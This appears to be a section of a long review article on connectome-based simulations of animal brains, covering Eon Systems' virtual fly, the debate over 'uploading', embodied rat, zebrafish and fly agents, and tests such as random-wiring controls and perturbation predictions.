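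A few recordings can show which networks are right. In the networks with the wrong preference, two types of neuron that feed into T4c had also swapped their preferences for light and dark. Recording from T4c in a real fly would rule out those networks and correct the predictions for the two input types.

Lappalainen's group also used artificial networks to study when this method should work. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, then tried to predict the activity of individual neurons from the wiring and the task alone. The typical correlation between predicted and true activity was 0.85 when each neuron had 10 per cent of the possible connections, but 0.38 when it had 80 per cent, because sparser wiring leaves a network fewer ways to do the same task. Knowing the approximate strengths of the connections raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density, so the method may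 work well for brains where synapse counts are a good guide to strength.

*FlyHack* (2026) examines how far conclusions about mechanisms in Lappalainen's model depend on which trained network researchers choose, how they intervene in it and which model they compare it with. Other groups fit their models to neural recordings instead of training them on a task. According to *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, researchers have done this with whole-brain models of the worm, using anatomy to limit which connections the models can use. Researchers have similarly used a method called BrainTrace to fit a spiking model of the fly brain to activity recorded at rest.

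The more of a model training can change, the less the result reveals about the animal. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) describes a network with the fly's pattern of connections, in which training can adjust the strength of each connection separately. The network learned tasks such as adding 38 and 45, which shows that the fly's wiring pattern can support such a calculation after training. But ordinary artificial networks can learn addition too, so the result reveals little about what flies do with that wiring.

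### The male fly and its public

The map of the male fly appeared in the journal *Cell* in September 2026. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) gives its final size as 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types. Because the brain and nerve cord came from the same animal with the neck intact, researchers can follow a signal from the eyes to the legs without combining maps from different flies.

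The map also lets researchers compare the sexes. Just under 5 per cent of the neurons in the male brain are either unique to males or differ in form from their female counterparts. Because these neurons have many connections, 12 per cent of male neurons show some difference in wiring. Most of the differences are in areas that control behaviour, while the neurons for sensing and moving are largely the same. A model built from a female fly should therefore predict a male's taste response to sugar reasonably well, but it would be a poor guide to his courtship.

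Anyone can download the data from Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome Project Page*, and within days people outside neuroscience were using it. Online videos showed fly brains playing the games Doom, Minecraft and Beat Saber, controlling a robot and trading cryptocurrency. Some viewers worried that people were torturing virtual flies.

Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not show the wiring turning sensations into movements. The creator of the Beat Saber demo said the network was overtrained on one piece of music and could not play others, so it hardly used its visual input. Other projects attached a flexible trainable program to the connectome or retrained the connections themselves. In either case, the training alone can produce the behavior, and a random network might have played just as well. Mineault welcomes the public interest but rejects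 the idea that anyone has uploaded a fly. Joining an intact connectome to a body, so that sensing and moving affect each other, is still a research problem.

### How far this is from a human brain

A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. The gap in data is even wider, as Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, shows in a survey of what researchers had recorded and mapped by late 2025:

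| Animal | Neurons | Largest share recorded individually | Complete wiring map of the brain by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | 50% | yes |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | 70–80% | no |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | 1% | yes |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 1–2% | no |
| Human | about 86 billion | close to 0% | no |

The recordings behind the high zebrafish figure captured only about one image a second, far too few to catch individual spikes. The fish is still the most promising animal for the next step because its larvae are transparent. Januszewski and Jain report that researchers have released a preliminary dataset with both the activity and the wiring of the same larval brain. This would let modellers check a network's predictions against the animal whose wiring it was built from, which neither Shiu nor Lappalainen could do.

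Cost is the main limit on wiring maps for mammals. A 2023 Wellcome Trust report estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, and correcting the tracing by hand another $7 billion to $21 billion. A complex mouse neuron can take a person 40 hours to correct, compared with less than half an hour for most fly neurons.

Schons argues in his essay that new methods could cut the total to about $100 million and the time to five years. One swells the tissue so that cheaper light microscopes can image it, another labels each neuron with its own colour, and a third automates much of the correction. But the cost per neuron would have to fall about 700-fold, from the more than $1,000 that Schons's guide gives for mice today to about $1.40 for each of 70 million neurons. No one has yet mapped a whole mouse brain with these methods. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*,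 a summary of the same research project, uses a budget of $100 billion for a human map, which would require a cost of little more than $1 per neuron.

Computing power is less of an obstacle. Schons estimates that a gaming computer can run a simple model of a fly's brain, that a mouse's would need about 20 graphics processors, and that a human's would need about 20,000. Moving data between processors slows large models more than the calculations do. A scan of a human brain detailed enough to trace its neurons would be harder to handle, because it would fill about a billion terabytes.

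Simulations have therefore grown much faster than the data needed to build them. The largest detailed simulation of a mouse's cortex, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku in 2025, has almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 regions (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). Its neurons are far more realistic than those in Shiu's model, with many compartments that each have their own voltage and flow of ions.

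But the simulation covers only about a seventh of the mouse's neurons, and the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* shows it at rest, not performing a task. Since nobody has mapped the wiring of a whole mouse cortex, the simulation's builders had to estimate most of the connections. Anton Arkhipov, one of the project's leaders, told GeekWire that running such a model on a supercomputer does not make it complete or accurate. He thinks simulations on the scale of a monkey's brain are now technically feasible but would need far more experimental data to be realistic.

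A group led by Jianfeng Feng at Fudan University in Shanghai has built a larger but much less detailed model. In 2024 they simulated all 86 billion neurons of a human brain on 14,012 GPUs, taking about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. They estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of Feng's brain, which shows bundles of fibres but not individual neurons. They gave each neuron around 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. When they converted the model's spikes into a simulated brain scan, it correlated moderately with Feng's real one. That is a weak test of the wiring, because each point in a scan averages the activity of tens of thousands of neurons, and very different circuits could produce the same average.

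Newer machines can run larger networks. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a simulator that handles 100 trillion synapses on the LineShine supercomputer, about twice as many as the Fudan model had. But without a human connectome, its users still have to guess which neurons those synapses should connect.

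## Giving the simulated brain a body and something to do

Shiu's model of the fly brain responds to sugar, but the response stops at a motor neuron. In a living fly, that neuron lifts the proboscis, which reaches the food and changes how the taste neurons fire. In the model, the taste neurons keep firing at the rate the experimenter chose, whatever the motor neuron does. A brain model becomes an agent only when its outputs change its later inputs, which requires a body and a world to move in.

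Wang-Chen and Ramdya (2026), in *The embodied brain*, describe behaviour as the product of two feedback loops, one between the nervous system and the body and one between the body and its surroundings. A simulation runs both by repeating five steps:

1. Something happens in the virtual world. For example, a front leg touches sugar.
2. A rule converts the event into firing in the sensory neurons that would respond to it in the animal.
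3. The brain model runs for a few milliseconds, and the activity spreads.
4. Another rule reads the firing of certain output neurons and converts it into a command to the body.
5. A physics engine, a program that calculates forces and collisions, moves the body for the same few milliseconds. The leg is now somewhere else, so the next round starts from different events.

The two conversion rules make up the brain-body interface. A wiring map of the brain supplies neither of them.

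Feedback can hide a model's mistakes. Suppose a simulated fly turns twice as sharply as it should towards sugar on its left. It overshoots, tastes more sugar on its right, turns back and may still reach the food, so reaching the food is weak evidence that the turning command was correct. If the feedback loop runs too slowly, the same mistake could make the fly swing from side to side without reaching the food.

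Wang-Chen and Ramdya value these models mainly because researchers can alter any combination of neurons, joints or surroundings. In an animal, light can control a small number of chosen neurons and drugs affect whole regions, but researchers have few ways to control groups of intermediate size. The simulated bodies are still crude. Most have rigid parts and lack detailed muscles and sense organs, and modellers often have to guess how strongly a signal should move a joint. Researchers also use body models of people to study walking and rehabilitation, but they have no human connectome to connect to them.

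### Inside Eon's fly

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems, whose long-term aim is to emulate human brains, released a video of a virtual fly. The fly walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and eats. A cloud of flickering dots beside it represents its brain.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the company built its virtual fly from existing parts. The brain is the model by Shiu, who works at Eon. Another group built the body, NeuroMechFly, from an X-ray scan of a real fly and gave it 87 independent joints. The brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. A spike in Shiu's model takes 1.8 milliseconds to reach the next neuron, so a signal can cross at most eight synapses between exchanges. Eon warns that this cycle may be too slow for some behaviours.

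The inputs follow known biology. Sugar on the virtual legs or proboscis activates the brain's taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae. For output, Eon mostly reads descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. A fly has more than 1,000 of them, but Eon reads only a few: oDN1 for forward speed, DNa01 and DNa02 for steering, and a small group for cleaning the antennae. For feeding, it reads the motor neuron MN9.

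Someone then has to decide how much movement the firing should produce. If DNa02 fires 40 more times a second on the left than on the right, the connectome does not specify whether the fly should turn by 10 degrees a second or by 100. Eon chose such values by hand and describes them as somewhat arbitrary. It suggests that they could eventually come from recordings of living flies, which would measure how a neuron's firing rate relates to the movement that follows.

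The brain model sends a speed and a direction to a walking controller, a separate program that moves the legs. NeuroMechFly's developers trained the controller to imitate real flies, and Eon modified it slightly. Eon compares its method to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. The comparison is reasonable for predicting where the fly goes, but it leaves out how the nervous system produces a step, which the nerve cord does in a living fly. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* puts the number of missing nerve-cord neurons at about 15,000.

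Eon's fly also cannot repeat the steering error in Minnick's model, because a hand-written rule converts DNa02's firing directly into a change of direction.

Eon runs Lappalainen's model of the visual system and feeds its activity into the brain model, but calls this input "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does. When the brain model runs without a body, an approaching object activates its escape neurons, but Eon had not yet connected them to an escape movement. The simulated fly also does not learn, and it largely lacks internal states such as hunger, which changes how a real fly responds to sugar.

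### The dispute over "uploading"

Eon's public statements were much bolder than its technical account. Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d’une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026) reproduces an 8 March post in which Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote "We've uploaded a fruit fly". According to Okezone's *Ilmuwan Sukses Ciptakan Replika Otak Digital Pertama di Dunia* (2026), co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross said the video showed a copy of a biological brain making a body move, not an animation or a reinforcement-learning policy imitating biology.

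This is partly true of the brain model, since nobody trained its connections to produce the behaviour, but it is misleading about what viewers saw. The leg movements came from controllers that engineers had trained to imitate flies, and the brain model only influenced when they ran and in which direction.

Andregg also claimed that the fly's behaviour was 91 per cent accurate. Eon's technical account gives no such figure for the embodied fly. Shiu's original model, which had no body, got 91 per cent of its testable predictions right. If Andregg's figure comes from there, it doesn't measure the embodied fly's behaviour.

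Two neuroscientists told The Verge they wanted more evidence. Shahab Bakhtiari of the University of Montreal thought Eon's article was not enough to support its claims, and Alexander Bates of Harvard had expected a detailed account of the whole procedure.

Preserving Hope objects more specifically that the body comes with ready-made routines for walking, grooming and feeding, so even a crude signal could make it look like a fly if it started each routine at a suitable moment. A few lines of code could do this by triggering grooming when there is dust, feeding when there is sugar, and walking otherwise. NeuroMechFly's own developers had published a video of similar behaviour with no connectome at all. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) describes realistic fly walking from a model with a worm's connectome. Eon could answer the objection by running its fly with a shuffled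 connectome, as Shiu's group did with the brain alone, but its account includes no such comparison.

Andregg replied to critics that there are different levels of uploading. Preserving Hope answers that by this logic Shiu's model was already a partial upload before it had a body, as was any other model using anatomical connections. The word "upload" would then no longer distinguish a copy of a particular animal from a model inspired by one. This seems right, and the minimum conditions for a brain emulation in the State of Brain Emulation Report are more useful here than the word. With or without a body, Eon's brain model includes nearly all the brain's neurons, uses a map of their synapses and runs on the timescale of spikes. But it distinguishes cell types only by whether they excite or inhibit, and gives all neurons the same electrical properties.

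Andregg went further and said that Eon believes the fly is conscious in a limited way. Eon gives no argument for this in its technical account, and Mineault, writing about the later craze for virtual flies, denies that virtual fly brains are conscious. The video can't help settle whether the fly is conscious if a short script could produce much the same behaviour.

Eon itself makes a more defensible claim. It calls the fly a platform for research and demonstration, and accepts that the result does not prove that wiring alone is enough to reproduce everything a fly does. Other researchers can improve on its working loop between a connectome-based brain and a physical body.

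### Connecting the wiring to muscles

One improvement would be to remove the ready-made walking controller. In April 2025 Srinivas Turaga's team at Janelia published a simulation of a whole fly that could walk and fly under the control of an artificial neural network. The Transmitter reported that the connectome could eventually guide the simulated fly instead.

Eon Systems also names adding the nerve cord as a useful direction for its own fly.

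If the model included a nerve cord and muscles, switching on a steering neuron such as DNa02 would properly test whether that neuron is enough to make the fly turn, because its signal could change the fly's direction only by changing how the legs move. In Eon's fly, the same experiment would produce a turn because somebody wrote that rule into the interface. Modellers would still have to compare any trained parts with recordings from living flies, since Lappalainen's networks showed that training can produce the wrong mechanism even when the wiring is correct.

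### Copying a rat's movements

A brain model with a body still needs something to determine which actions it takes. Eon's fly approaches food because of the taste pathways in its wiring and how its makers chose to connect them to movement. An untrained network has no such pathways, so its builders have to supply a goal, usually as a reward.

The simplest goal is to move as a real animal moved. Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues trained a virtual rat with this goal in *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours* (2024). They used six cameras to film rats wandering freely around an arena while electrodes recorded from either the motor cortex or part of the striatum, two brain areas that help control movement. Software tracked 23 points on each animal and fitted a virtual skeleton to them. The recordings totalled 607 hours.

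For training, they selected more than 840 five-second clips of varied behaviour. Fifty times a second, the network received the current state of the virtual body and the real rat's body positions over the next fraction of a second. It then chose a turning force for each of 38 actuators. The reward at each moment depended on how closely several features of the resulting movement matched the real rat's. If the virtual rat strayed too far, the program stopped the attempt and started again.

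The network was learning inverse dynamics, which means working out the forces that will produce a desired movement. To reach for a cup of coffee, for example, the brain has to turn the hand's intended path into commands to the muscles (Harvard Gazette, 2024).

The turning force needed at a single joint is simple to calculate. Suppose a forearm weighs 1.5 kilograms, is 30 centimetres long and is held out horizontally. Its weight acts about 15 centimetres from the elbow, so keeping it still takes a turning force of 1.5 × 9.8 × 0.15, or about 2.2 newton-metres. If the forearm is treated as a uniform rod, accelerating it upward at 10 radians per second squared takes another 0.45 newton-metres. In a whole body, moving one joint also pushes on the others, and the feet slip or grip the floor. The network learned to handle these effects by trial and error.

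It also succeeded on movements outside its training clips, and Aldarondo and colleagues could run it on the full 607 hours. Most of the error came from the virtual rat's position gradually drifting from the real rat's, while its posture stayed much closer.

They then tried to predict how many times each of the real rat's neurons would spike in each 20-millisecond interval. They based some predictions on measurements of the rat's movement, such as its posture, joint speeds or estimated forces, and others on the artificial network's activity as it copied the same movement. The network's activity gave better predictions for most neurons in both brain areas, even though the virtual rat's movements differed slightly from the real rat's.

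Two further checks support the idea that inverse dynamics was responsible. Changing the virtual body's mass, or making its head heavier or lighter relative to the rest, often made the network worse at imitating the rat and predicting its neural activity. Networks trained on a different task, such as predicting the result of a given force, also predicted neural activity less well than the original network.

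Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2025) later reported in *Author Correction* that a software error had excluded many neurons. The corrected analysis used 2,654 neurons from the striatum instead of 1,249, and 1,177 from the motor cortex instead of 843. The results remained much the same.

The evidence is still correlational. Aldarondo and colleagues point out that some complicated combination of movement measurements should predict the neurons' activity equally well, because the network computes such a combination. They also accept that the activity might serve another purpose, such as learning new movements. To find out, researchers would need to disturb the rat's brain and the network in comparable ways.

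The researchers perturbed the network alone, by changing its built-in random variation. The network had learned to reduce this variation in some respects and allow it in others, depending on the behaviour. When the researchers spread the same amount of noise evenly, or reversed the pattern, the virtual rat imitated less accurately and failed more often. This agrees with a theory that good controllers correct only the variations that matter for the task. A person reaching for a cup, for example, can let the elbow's path vary as long as the hand reaches the cup.

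The virtual rat is limited as an agent because its goals come only from recordings of rats. It can copy a rat that walks across the arena, but it can't decide to cross the arena itself. Aldarondo and colleagues suggest using networks like theirs as the lower part of a larger system, in which another network would choose what to do.

### A fish that gives up and tries again

Animals explore and change what they are doing even when nobody rewards them. Researchers try to reproduce this with intrinsic motivation, a reward that the agent calculates from its own experience. A common version rewards surprise, so the agent seeks out whatever it cannot yet predict. A well-known flaw is that the agent may spend its time watching random noise, which never becomes predictable.

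Keller, Tornell and colleagues looked to the behaviour of young zebrafish for a better reward in *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents* (2025). In 2019, Yu Mu and colleagues had held fish still while stripes moved past, as if a current were carrying the fish backwards. Swimming had no effect on the stripes. The fish struggled, gave up for a while, and later tried again.

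Mu's group also found much of the mechanism. Certain neurons signal that a swimming attempt has failed. Astrocytes, brain cells that are not neurons, add up these signals and, when the total is high enough, activate neurons that suppress swimming. By altering the astrocytes' activity, the group showed that the fish do not reliably give up without them.

Keller and colleagues built a virtual fish with five motorised joints and trained it in two stages. It first learned to hold its position in a current, with a reward that also encouraged it to rest once it was back in place. Meanwhile, a separate network learned to predict what the fish would see after each action. They then froze this network, which served as the fish's memory of how swimming normally works.

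In the second stage, they fixed the fish's head in place and showed it moving stripes, as Mu had done. A new prediction network learned to make predictions in these unfamiliar conditions. The mismatch ε between the two networks is proportional to the squared distance between their predictions. It is large when the fish swims, because the old network predicts that the scene will change and the new one learns to predict that it won't. It should be small when the fish rests, because a resting fish sees the stripes drift past in both settings.

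The reward is the difference between the present mismatch and its recent average ε̂, whichever is larger:

r = |ε̂ − ε|

A separate penalty discourages effort. Keller and colleagues describe the running average of the mismatch as building up slowly, like the signal in the astrocytes. Their printed formula gives a weight of 0.99 to the newest mismatch and 0.01 to the old average, which would nearly erase the old average at each step. A slow build-up requires the opposite weights, which the example below uses.

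Suppose the mismatch is 1 when the fish swims and 0 when it rests, and the average starts at 0. Ignoring the penalty for effort, the first step of swimming gives a reward of 0.99. As the average rises, the reward shrinks to 0.37 after 100 steps and 0.13 after 200. If the fish now stops, the mismatch drops to 0 while the average is still about 0.86, so resting immediately gives a reward of 0.86. That reward fades too, and eventually swimming gives the larger reward again, so the fish has a reason to keep switching.

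The virtual fish developed a stable pattern of switching between swimming and resting within 10 million training steps. Fish with four established kinds of intrinsic reward, including one for surprise, eventually either swam or rested all the time.

To compare the agent with real fish, Keller and colleagues used Mu's recordings of about 300,000 brain cells. They averaged the activity around each switch between swimming and resting, then paired every cell with the artificial unit that matched it best. By this measure, the agent accounted for nearly all the activity that was consistent from one fish to another.

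The score is impressive, but the test is fairly easy because averaging around a switch reduces each cell's activity to a simple curve, and choosing the best match from many units makes a good fit more likely. These choices don't explain the whole result, because an untrained agent and several other controls scored lower under the same procedure.

A more serious reservation is that the reward already contains the mechanism that Mu found. It has a signal for failed swimming and a quantity that adds up those failures, so a network that learns to predict this reward would be expected to develop similar signals. The study shows that such a reward can produce both the fish's behaviour and much of its brain activity, but it is weaker evidence that real fish pursue this reward. The agent's goal also comes partly from its designers, because it depends on a memory that came from training with a reward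 they chose. A useful next test would be to silence the units that resemble astrocytes and see whether the virtual fish keeps struggling.

### Twenty reasons for a fly to explore

Several of the same researchers, including Reece Keller and Aran Nayebi, took part in a broader comparison, *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, October 2026). The team trained virtual flies with 20 different intrinsic rewards. Some encouraged the fly to seek what it could not predict, some to vary its experiences as much as possible, and others to gain control over what it sensed.

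All the agents used the NeuroMechFly body. Every tenth of a second, a recurrent network chose one of seven actions: walk forward, turn gently or sharply to either side, stop, or groom. Lower-level controllers carried out the action using movements recorded from real flies. The agents trained in arenas with three sources of smell and between 12 and 50 obstacles. Each method learned from 50 million decisions, or about 58 days of a fly's life.

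Kutscher and colleagues then stopped the learning and placed each virtual fly on a floating ball, in darkness and without smells. This copied a 2023 experiment in which Brezovec and colleagues recorded the brains of nine real flies as they walked on a ball. In one small region, the difference in activity between the brain's left and right sides weakly predicted which way the fly would turn 8 to 15 seconds later.

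The best overall match came from a method called DIAYN, short for "Diversity is all you need". At the start of each training run, the program gives the agent a random skill number, z. A second network tries to guess the number from what the agent senses. The agent earns a reward for being easy to identify and for choosing its actions unpredictably:

r = log q(z | s) − log π(a | s, z)

Here q is the probability that the second network gives to the correct skill when the agent senses s, and π is the probability that the agent would choose the action it took, a. If q is 0.5 and π is 0.25, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. If the agent were certain to choose that action, π would be 1 and the reward would fall to −0.69. Raising q to 0.9 while π stays at 0.25 gives a reward of 1.28. Each skill therefore tends to become a recognisable habit that still allows some variation, such as wandering mostly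 to the left.

Kutscher and colleagues tested how well they could predict which way the fly would turn 8 to 15 seconds later, first from its internal activity and then from its speed and turning alone. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| | From internal activity | From movement alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 66.5% | 60.5% | 1.10 |
| DIAYN | 82.1% | 74.7% | 1.10 |
| Never Give Up | 65.4% | 66.3% | 0.99 |

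Kutscher and colleagues emphasise the ratio between the two measures, which is the same for DIAYN as for real flies. But DIAYN's turns are much more predictable than a fly's by both measures, and Never Give Up, one of the curiosity methods, is closer to the fly on each. The argument for DIAYN is that its internal activity, like the fly's, contains information about future turns that its current movement doesn't reveal. Never Give Up's internal activity adds no such information. Nine of the 20 methods did worse than both, producing either no turns or turns in only one direction.

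DIAYN also reproduced differences between individuals. Some real flies turn mostly left and others mostly right, and the nine DIAYN runs, each with a different skill, had a similar spread. Two other agents that used the same schedule of skills, one of them untrained, varied much less. This suggests the spread came from what DIAYN had learned, not simply from assigning a skill to each run.

The DIAYN network's internal activity also had a similar structure to the brain's. In the recorded brain region, the difference in activity between the two sides correlates with turning (0.19), and their sum correlates with forward speed (0.43). Kutscher and colleagues searched the network for a pair of activity patterns with the same relationship and found one with correlations of 0.15 and 0.41. The best pair in an untrained network reached 0.02 and 0.11.

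A lasting habit would let an agent predict a turn ten seconds ahead even without planning. The network receives the skill number as an input throughout the run, and if that skill favours left turns, the next turn will probably be to the left. Kutscher and colleagues favour a similar explanation for real flies. They suggest that a small brain may do best with one fairly fixed way of exploring, while evolution keeps a variety of habits in the population so that flies together cover more ground.

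The comparison is useful because most candidates failed it, but it covers only a small part of a fly's life. The virtual flies could only move on a flat surface, stop and groom, and the recordings came from flies in the dark with nothing to find. Kutscher and colleagues expect that a richer world, with uneven ground and things to find, may favour different intrinsic rewards.

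## Testing whether the borrowed mechanism does the work

The digital sphinx is a virtual fly whose builders deliberately gave it a worm's connectome. It still walks, which shows that an agent can behave like an animal without working like one.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues built the sphinx from a wiring map of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. They set the strength of each connection by counting its synapses, and used the neurotransmitter to decide whether it excites or inhibits. The network controls a simulated fly by repeating four steps:

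1. A set of 148 sensors measures the angles of the fly's legs and body and how quickly they are changing.
2. Each of the worm's 82 sensory neurons receives a random mixture of these measurements, whether it normally responds to touch, chemicals or something else.
3. The activity spreads through the worm's connections to its motor neurons.
4. A decoder, which is a separate artificial network, converts the motor neurons' activity into turning forces for 42 actuators in the fly's six legs.

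Reinforcement learning changed only the decoder, training it to copy the joint movements of real walking flies. The sphinx learned to walk very realistically, with natural joint angles and coordination between the legs. But worms move by wiggling, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has in its whole body. Brunton's team concluded that researchers can learn nothing about either animal from the model.

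They argue that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well, because all the learning took place in the decoder. The moving legs send rhythmic signals to the worm's neurons, whose activity rises and falls with different delays, and the decoder can combine these rhythms into new ones. Suppose one neuron's activity follows sin θ and another's follows cos θ, where θ is the stage of the step. If a joint's movement has to lead the first neuron by 60 degrees, it needs sin(θ + 60°), which equals 0.5 sin θ + 0.87 cos θ. The decoder only has to learn the weights 0.5 and 0.87, and many networks could supply the two rhythms. Engineers call this method reservoir computing. They leave a recurrent network fixed, often with random connections, and train only the part that reads its activity.

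Reviewers for the journal *eLife* accepted the basic point but noted that the team had not tried a random network. One asked for versions with random wiring, a shuffled worm connectome or some other simple source of changing signals. Another pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so their wiring may have contributed a useful rhythm. A third suspected that walking is an easy case and that the worm's connectome would perform poorly on tasks such as visual navigation. The same reviewer asked how the team could have recognised a meaningless model if they had not known from the start that the brain was wrong.

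Eon's fly uses hand-written rules instead of a trained decoder, but its leg movements also come from a trained component. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga says that any random network might produce a walking fly if it were connected to the body the way Eon's is. Shiu agrees that Eon's fly is not a full copy and would prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

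### Four tests, from weakest to strongest

To judge a claim that an agent works as a brain does, a reader first needs to know which component the claim is about, which animal it came from and at what level of detail the two should match. The next step is to find out which of these tests the agent has passed:

| Test | What a pass rules out | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent behaves like the animal | Mechanisms that cannot produce the behaviour | A different mechanism may produce the same behaviour |
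| Its internal activity matches recordings from the animal | Mechanisms that need clearly different internal signals | The matching signals may play no part in the behaviour |
| It does better than versions with random or shuffled wiring | The possibility that any similar network would do | The wiring may help for a reason that does not apply to the animal |
| It correctly predicts the effects of new perturbations | Mechanisms in which the disturbed parts have different effects | Parts that nobody has disturbed may work differently |

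A result is much stronger evidence if the builders did not use the same data to make the model. The sphinx walks like real flies, but its training rewarded it for doing so. A behavioural test is more demanding in unfamiliar situations, such as the memory test in which Centaur recalled 256 digits.

### Matching a brain as closely as another brain does

No two brains are identical, so a model of the brain shouldn't have to match any one of them perfectly. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose that a model should match a brain as closely as brains match one another. Their test applies this standard to both behaviour and internal activity, whereas Alan Turing's original test compares only behaviour.

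Researchers choose a measure of the distance between two sets of responses to the same stimuli. They calculate this distance for every pair of animals, then for the model and each animal. The model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets of distances and the model's distances are not systematically larger.

Suppose recordings from one mouse predict another mouse's activity with an average correlation of 0.65, and the model's predictions reach 0.60. The model then predicts a mouse's activity 92 per cent as well as another mouse's recordings do, though 0.60 looks mediocre against a perfect score of 1.

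Recordings are also noisy, which lowers every score. To correct for this, researchers divide the raw correlation by the square root of the product of two reliabilities, one for the recorded neurons and one for the predictions. If the reliabilities are 0.64 and 0.81, the square root of their product is 0.72, and a raw correlation of 0.48 becomes 0.67.

By this standard, some models are closer to the brain than their raw scores suggest. Feather and colleagues report that models reach about 90 per cent of the similarity between animals for mouse visual cortex and for a common test of object recognition in monkeys. Models are still far below the similarity between animals for part of the monkey's frontal cortex, and they also fall short for human hearing and language. Where models are already close to this limit, Feather and colleagues recommend harder experiments instead of small improvements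 on the old ones.

The statistical rule is weak when there are few animals, because failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that two things are alike. Three animals give three pairs and three model scores, and a standard rank test on samples that small can't produce a p-value below 0.1. Even a terrible model would therefore pass this part at the usual threshold of 0.05. Only the requirement that the model's distances not be systematically larger could exclude it, and the definition doesn't specify how much larger they may be. Researchers could fix this by deciding in advance how much worse than another brain a model may be.

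Poor data can also make the test too easy. If researchers record few neurons or use simple stimuli, animals will appear to have little in common and a model can match them more easily. Feather and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend checking whether the similarity between animals rises as the dataset grows.

Researchers may also design models to score well instead of to explain the brain. Feather and colleagues answer that their test is not tied to any one measure, and that scientists should use several. This makes it harder to exploit a single score, but readers learn little from a claim that a model passed the NeuroAI Turing Test unless the researchers name the measure, preferably one they chose before seeing the results.

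### Controls with random wiring

The sphinx's reviewers wanted a control that can test any agent with borrowed wiring. Researchers keep the body, the task and the amount of training the same and change only which neurons connect to which. If the agent does just as well, its success did not depend on the particular wiring. Shiu's group did this by shuffling the connections in a simulated fly brain, and ARC Prize used the same reasoning when it replaced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's modules.

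Testing agents with trained parts takes more care. The sphinx's decoder was trained on one particular network. If someone shuffled the worm's connections and kept the old decoder, the fly would probably fall over, but only because the decoder no longer suited its inputs. A fair comparison trains a new decoder for each shuffled network.

Researchers also need to compare the true wiring with many shuffled versions, since a single one may do badly by chance. If the true wiring were no better than a shuffled version, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of beating all of 19 shuffled versions and a 1 in 100 chance of beating all of 99.

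What the shuffle preserves also matters. A completely random network may fail just because it has too much excitation. Minnick's rewired flies avoided this problem because each neuron kept its number of connections and their signs. Lappalainen and colleagues removed information more gradually from their model of fly vision. One version kept the connections between individual cells but let training set the synapse counts, while another kept only which types of cell connect. Comparing such versions can show which details of the wiring a model needs, but not whether the animal uses those details in the same way.

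### Predicting what a new perturbation will do

In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues used an artificial example to show why recordings are not enough to tell how a circuit is wired. They simulated two circuits, each with two areas, A and B. After a stimulus, both areas become active or both stay quiet. In one circuit, signals travel only from A to B, while in the other they travel both ways. The researchers adjusted the circuits until each neuron had almost the same average activity in both. Silencing B helps to tell the circuits apart, because it can't affect A in the one-way circuit.

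They then trained artificial networks to reproduce each circuit's activity, without using data on how the circuit was wired or what happened when B was disturbed. In some networks, which were generic, any unit could excite some units and inhibit others. The rest had biological constraints. For example, each neuron could only excite or only inhibit others, and inhibitory neurons could connect only within their own area.

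Sourmpis's team repeated the comparison with recordings from mice that had learned to lick a spout after feeling a touch on a whisker. They fitted the networks to 1,500 neurons from six brain areas, then predicted how silencing each area would change the probability of licking. Lower numbers are better throughout this table:

| | Generic network | Network with biological constraints |
|---|---|---|
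| Mismatch with undisturbed activity, one-way circuit | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Mismatch with undisturbed activity, two-way circuit | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Error in predicting perturbations, both circuits | 48.5 points | 7 points |
| Mismatch with undisturbed activity, mice | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Error in predicting perturbations, mice | 21 points | 16 points |

The generic networks fitted normal activity slightly better but predicted perturbations worse. When the researchers silenced area B in them, every trial became a hit, although the real effect was small or zero. Choosing between the models by how well they fitted the recordings would have led to the wrong one.

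The two constraints accounted for most of the improvement. Making the neurons spike did not help significantly. Sourmpis and colleagues suggest that the constraints helped because the light acts on particular types of cell, so a model needs to get the immediate effects of those cells right. Other perturbations may depend on other details. The advantage in mice was modest, and the constrained model underestimated the effect of silencing three of the six areas.

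Perturbations can also help to build a model. Cowley, Calhoun and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour*, silenced different types of visual neuron in male flies and observed how their courtship changed. They trained a network to reproduce this behaviour, each time switching off the unit matching the silenced neuron type. The network largely predicted how five of these neuron types respond to visual stimuli, although it was trained without any neural recordings. The silencing results were used in training, so the recordings are the independent test.

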